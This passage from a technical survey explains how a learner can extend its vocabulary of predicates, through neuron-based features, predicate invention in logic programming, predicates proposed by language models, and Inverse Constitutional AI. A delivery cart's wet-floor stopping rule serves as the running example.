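More recent findings favour neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Nick Cammarata (October 2026), in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", estimates that about nine in ten neurons in one open model have a single main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic (November 2026), in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1", reports that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

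These results make a vocabulary of neurons more plausible. Such a vocabulary would also avoid shortcuts caused by training on a rule's labels, because the neurons exist before anyone writes the rule. But someone has to name each neuron by looking at what activates it, and a neuron that responds mainly to one thing may also respond to others that would cause a safety rule to give wrong results.

Some concepts may also have no neuron of their own. Rozenfeld and colleagues detected 95.5% of their elements' occurrences from the outputs of the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, compared with 82.3% from the outputs of the layers that contain the neurons. Elements such as "building trust" may depend on too much context for one neuron to capture.

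An engineer who names a neuron "making a threat" should test it on texts that contain either a threat or angry language but not both, such as a politely worded threat and a furious complaint that threatens nobody.

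## Adding predicates to a vocabulary

When a vocabulary lacks a predicate that a constraint needs, an engineer or a program has to add one. How much a program can do by itself depends on whether the new predicate only names a combination of old ones or brings in information the learner did not have.

### New names and new information

An engineer could add a variable s, defined as v × v, to the cart's product vocabulary. The dry-floor rule (v × v) ≤ (4 × d) then becomes s ≤ (4 × d). Under the probabilistic grammar in which products are likely, and with v, d and s equally probable, the rule's description length falls from 17 bits to about 14.2. The rule is then about seven times as probable, so a search that tries probable rules first will reach it sooner.

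But adding s doesn't let the learner express any new constraints, because v × v can replace s wherever it appears. Rules that do not use s also get slightly longer. For example, (1 ≤ d and v ≤ 2) grows by about 1.2 bits, because each of its two variables now has a probability of one third instead of one half.

The predicate wet cannot be defined from speed v and distance d, because a wet state and a dry one can have the same values of both. A moisture sensor could tell the two states apart.

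Some additions, such as the ratio v²/d, let the threshold vocabulary express more without requiring the cart to measure anything new. A program can find additions of this kind by trying out formulas.

### Predicate invention in logic programming

Researchers in inductive logic programming use the term predicate invention for a learner that creates predicates its user did not supply. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, give the example of learning "grandparent" from "mother" and "father". Without invention, the learner needs four rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. With invention, it needs only three:

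```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,B).
inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

The invented predicate inv means "parent". It reduces the program from 12 literals to seven, where a literal is one predicate with its arguments.

Cropper and Morel call predicate invention *necessary* if every solution in the hypothesis space uses an invented predicate. They call it *useful* if some solution with invented predicates is smaller than every solution without them. In the grandparent example, invention is useful but not necessary.

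A new predicate is "necessary" here when no finite theory can be written without it, not when the data lack information. Stahl points out in *Predicate Invention in ILP*, an overview of early systems, that a finite set of examples never requires a new predicate, because the learner can return the list of positive examples as its theory. With infinitely many examples, a finite theory may need new predicates, but no algorithm can always determine whether it does. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that suitable extra predicates exist whenever a program could list all the true facts.

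Kleene's theorem concerns facts about named things, such as "run 17 was safe", so it does not give the cart its missing predicate. An invented predicate can distinguish run 17 from run 18 by name, but that doesn't help the cart decide what to do on run 19.

MOBAL, one of the systems in Stahl's overview, invents predicates to explain exceptions. When a rule fails in some cases, MOBAL looks for a known predicate that separates those cases from the rest. If there is none, it creates a new predicate, uses the two groups as positive and negative examples, and tries to learn a definition. If that fails too, it waits for more exceptions. For the cart, the exceptions to the dry-floor rule would be crashes on wet floors. MOBAL could group these crashes under a new predicate, but it could define the predicate only if the records included something related to water, such as the time since the last cleaning.

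Predicate invention can also fail because the grammar is too restrictive. Stahl (1995), in *The Appropriateness of Predicate Invention as Bias Shift Operation in ILP*, proves that in some restricted languages, adding new predicates does not make a failed learning task solvable.

Cropper and Morel's system, POPPI, adds predicate invention to the learner Popper. It generates a program and tests it on the examples. If the program misses a positive example, POPPI rules out every more specific version of it. If the program accepts a negative example, POPPI rules out every more general version. POPPI can also invent predicates by using placeholder names (inv1, inv2 and so on) in its rules, and it works out how many arguments each one takes. Because it tries the smallest programs first, it won't choose a program with an invented predicate if a shorter one without it works.

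In one experiment, a robot had to learn to move a fixed number of steps to the right. For 16 steps, POPPI can write one rule that defines inv1 as four steps and another that uses inv1 four times. Together these take 10 literals, while a single rule that lists every step takes 17. POPPI learned much faster than Popper, but the recorded times exaggerate the difference. Both systems could use at most five conditions per rule, so Popper's hypothesis space contained no solution for eight or more steps. Popper quickly reported this, but Cropper and Morel recorded its time as the full two-minute limit. Popper also failed to find a solution in time when it was allowed 24 conditions.

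They also tested predicate invention on ten programming puzzles that did not need it. Accuracy barely changed, but most puzzles took longer with invention. Finding a duplicate in a list took 91 seconds instead of 48, and finding a list's length took 25 instead of 16.

### Libraries of reusable parts

A learner that works on many tasks can reuse what it invents. *Turning 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, 2020) describes a system that first tries to solve every task with a single rule. It adds the solutions to its background knowledge, then tries the remaining tasks again, allowing one more rule, and so on. This worked substantially better than learning each task separately. But the system keeps everything it learns, and too much irrelevant background knowledge makes learning worse. A later system, Forgetgol, therefore removes learned programs as well as adding them.

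Program synthesis researchers call this approach library learning. The best-known system, DreamCoder, alternates between solving tasks and searching its solutions for shared parts, which it turns into new functions. A successor, LILO, uses a language model to help write the programs and to give the new functions readable names. If such a system learned stopping rules for many carts, it would probably add a function for squaring a number. It could not add the predicate "wet", because it builds every new function from the operations and inputs it started with.

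### Building a predicate from a conflict

A program can also add predicates only when the data show that its vocabulary is inadequate. *Data-Driven Precondition Inference with Learned Features* (Padhi, Sharma and Millstein, 2016) describes a tool called PIE, which learns the conditions under which a piece of code works correctly. PIE runs the code on many test inputs and divides them into good and bad ones. If every predicate has the same value for a good input and a bad one, PIE searches for a new predicate that separates them, starting with the shortest expressions. Once no such pairs remain, a separate algorithm combines the predicates into a rule.

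For example, a function called sub takes a text, a starting position i and a length n, and returns that part of the text. Suppose that PIE starts with predicates for whether i and n are positive or negative. With the text "pie", the function works for i = 1 and n = 1, but it fails for i = 1 and n = 3, and for i = 2 and n = 2. Both numbers are positive in all three tests, so the existing predicates cannot separate them. The correct new predicate is

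i + n ≤ length of the text.

But i + n ≠ 4 also happens to separate these three tests. Such coincidences are less likely with more conflicting inputs, so PIE uses up to 16 at a time.

Padhi and colleagues tested PIE, starting with no predicates, on 101 tasks from libraries for the programming language OCaml. It found the correct condition for 87, including two that revealed undocumented behaviour. In ten of the 14 failures, the condition needed a statement about every element of a list, which PIE's grammar could not express. In a few others, the test inputs covered too narrow a range. For instance, PIE did not learn that one function fails when called to produce an extremely long text, because the tests did not include such a case.

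Waiting for conflicts also keeps the vocabulary small. In 52 of the successful tasks, PIE added one to five predicates, usually one. If it had generated every predicate up to the necessary size in advance, it would have had at least 55 in the median task and 18,051 in the largest.

Separating the search for predicates from the search for rules helped too. On 89 problems that required a loop invariant, a version of PIE solved 84 in an average of 28 seconds. When the program that builds predicates had to build the whole invariant, it solved 61 and took an average of 567 seconds.

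The cart's threshold vocabulary produces conflicts that this method can resolve. One is between a safe stop from 1.2 m/s and a crash from 1.8 m/s, both with a person 0.5 m ahead on a dry floor. If PIE could use multiplication, it could build the predicate (v × v) ≤ (4 × d). From these two runs alone, it would produce a shorter predicate, such as (v × v) ≤ 2, but further conflicts could rule that out.

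If a wet run and a dry run have exactly the same speed and distance, however, no formula in v and d can distinguish them, and PIE will search until it runs out of time. If the cart also recorded moisture as a number m, PIE could build a predicate such as m ≥ 3 without anyone specifying that water matters. An engineer who does not know what is missing can therefore help by recording more about each run than the current rule needs.

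Extra records also make accidental explanations possible. Suppose each run has many irrelevant yes-or-no entries that vary at random. About half of them will separate any given pair of runs, but only about one in 32,768 will separate eight safe runs from eight unsafe ones. A predicate that explains 16 varied runs is therefore much more credible than one built from one crash and one safe stop, which is little more than a guess.

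### Vocabularies written by language models

GAVEL used a language model to write training examples for predicates that researchers had chosen. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2026) uses language models to choose the predicates as well. One model reads sample texts and proposes predicates, their argument types and limits on rule length. Another looks for missing or redundant concepts, and the two repeat this for up to five rounds. A third model translates the texts into logical facts. A conventional learner then searches for rules that balance length against errors.

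They tested the system on two invented tasks. In one, it had to learn which shoes suit business occasions. In the other, based on the game Zendo, it had to find a hidden rule about the colours, sizes and positions of pieces. One in ten training labels was wrong. The other two methods in the table use language models to propose and refine hypotheses directly. The ranges cover four language models, except that Iterative Hypothesis Refinement failed completely with one of them.

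| Method | Accuracy on shoes | Accuracy on Zendo |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates from language models, rules from a logic learner | 88% | 77–81% |
| Iterative Hypothesis Refinement | 95–98% | 47–60% |
| HypoGeniC | 52–83% | 47–73% |

The logic learner helped most on Zendo, where rules relate several pieces to one another. On shoes, it did worse than Iterative Hypothesis Refinement.

Every description in the shoe task stated the shoe's colour, material, style, price and comfort, and the hidden rules used only these five properties. The models had to turn words into predicates, but they never had to identify a relevant property that was missing from the text. The researchers could test this ability by deleting comfort from the descriptions and keeping it in the hidden rules.

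Robot planning is a harder test because researchers deliberately leave out predicates the robot needs. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) starts with little more than the predicates needed to state a goal, such as "the table has been wiped". A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, looks at pictures from human demonstrations and proposes more predicates, such as "no objects are on top of the table". It also judges whether each one is true in each picture. A search then keeps the predicates that make planning efficient. With fewer than 15 demonstrations, a real robot learned enough to solve longer tasks in new rooms. In three simulated settings, the method succeeded more often than the alternatives tested.

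This approach has two weaknesses for safety. When the model answers "unknown", the program counts the predicate as false, so a floor that might be wet would count as dry. The demonstrations also contain only successful actions. A predicate that only helps prevent accidents might therefore not improve the plans, and the search might discard it.

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of data. A language model proposes how each action changes a predicate. For example, picking up a toy makes "on the table" false. The system then trains a neural network to detect the predicate in a way that fits the proposed changes, and the network's errors help the language model revise its proposal. Across seven sets of tasks, the system succeeded two to four times as often as methods that relied only on pretrained models. It learned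 three to four times as fast as methods that used only data.

However, Wang and colleagues withhold only predicates whose truth can change during a task. They assume that designers supply the static ones, which stay true or false throughout. If a floor stayed wet for a whole delivery, "wet" would be static, and the cart's designers would have to supply it.

Predicates learned from data can also be hard to read. The system in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) gives them labels such as P2_1, and people have to infer what they mean from the actions that require or change them. Language models supply readable names, but a predicate's detector may not match its name. In tests on pictures of stacked blocks, *ViPlan* (2025) found that some vision-language models performed close to chance when judging whether a block was "clear", meaning that no other block was on top of it. Newer models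 may do better, but accuracy needs to be checked separately for each predicate.

*TANDEM* (2026) describes a robot system that writes a definition for every new predicate and uses that definition as a question about the camera image. To evaluate IsOpen(box), for example, a vision-language model checks whether the box in the picture is open. The new predicates help describe steps that the robot hands over to a human operator. A cart could similarly ask somebody to take over when the condition of the floor is uncertain.

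These robot systems recover predicates that their designers withheld, so language models can usefully extend a vocabulary. But the missing information was generally visible in the images. A thin film of water may not be visible, and if a model proposes the predicate "the floor is wet", the system still needs a way to detect whether it is true.

### Principles in plain English

A language model can also apply rules written in ordinary language, without a fixed list of predicates. The rule "Slow down when the floor makes stopping harder" covers water, ice and spilled oil, even if nobody thought of oil beforehand.

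Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, learn such principles from people's choices between pairs of answers. The name refers to constitutional AI, a method that trains language models using feedback based on written principles. Their program works backwards from the choices. It looks for a list c of at most n principles that maximises

agreement(p₀, p_M(c)),

where p₀ stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match.

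A language model generates principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests how often each remaining principle leads a model to make the original choice, and returns the best ones.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether this works for preferences that a model does not already share. They took human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset and reversed them all, so that the "better" answer was the one people had rejected. The model agreed with 34% of the reversed choices without principles and 61% with learned principles. But reversing the model's original answers would have given about 66%, so the principles did not capture everything the model already had available.

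The meaning of a principle also depends on the model that applies it. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-4o followed principles it had written and agreed with 66% of the reversed choices, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. Both models are old, and current ones probably follow unusual instructions better, but replacing the model may still change what a safety rule permits even if its wording stays the same. A solver cannot check a rule that uses the phrase "makes stopping harder" until somebody defines the phrase precisely.

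Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them. For the cart, if cleaners mop only in the mornings, "drive slowly on wet floors" and "drive slowly in the morning" could fit the same choices. The first rule sounds more sensible, but the choices don't favor it, so a model that selects it is using prior information about floors.

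The program's default settings are also unsuitable for rare dangers. To avoid overly specific principles, the program discards any that apply to less than 10% of the data. If 5% of the cart's trips were on wet floors, it would discard a principle about wet floors even if that principle was always right.

### What an addition costs

Naming a combination of existing terms doesn't add any new constraints, but it can favor wrong rules along with the right one. For example, defining s as v × v shortens the dangerous rule s ≤ (7 × d) by exactly as much as the correct rule s ≤ (4 × d).

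A predicate that adds new information enlarges the hypothesis space much more. If a grammar can combine n yes-or-no predicates freely, and every pattern of truth values is possible, it can express 2^(2ⁿ) rules with different effects. Four predicates give 65,536 rules, and a fifth raises this to about 4.3 billion. Kim and colleagues' guarantee for learning from demonstrations requires a number of tasks that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so one extra predicate doubles the number of tasks and ten multiply it by 1,024. A preference for short rules can reduce the data needed, but only if the correct rule is short.

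This is a good reason to add predicates in response to conflicts, as PIE does, instead of adding every predicate that might matter. But PIE needs examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour. A learner trained only on safe drives will have no such conflicts to respond to, so people have to suggest new predicates from what they know about brakes and floors.

The learner then needs data that record the new predicate. If a year of old logs contains only speed and distance, the learner can't tell which of those states were on wet floors, even after "wet" is added to the grammar. Suppose 2% of states are on wet floors and between the wet and dry limits, as in the earlier example of 1,000 labelled states. Only these states can show that the dry-floor rule is wrong. If an engineer starts recording moisture today and the states are independent, about 150 states will be needed for a 95% chance of including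 at least one of this kind. Wetting part of the floor and running braking tests with a dummy would be much quicker.

Old camera footage might fill the gap if a vision model can recognise water in it. The engineer would have to test the model on floors that somebody had inspected, because a crash on a wet floor that the model labelled dry would count as evidence against the correct rule.
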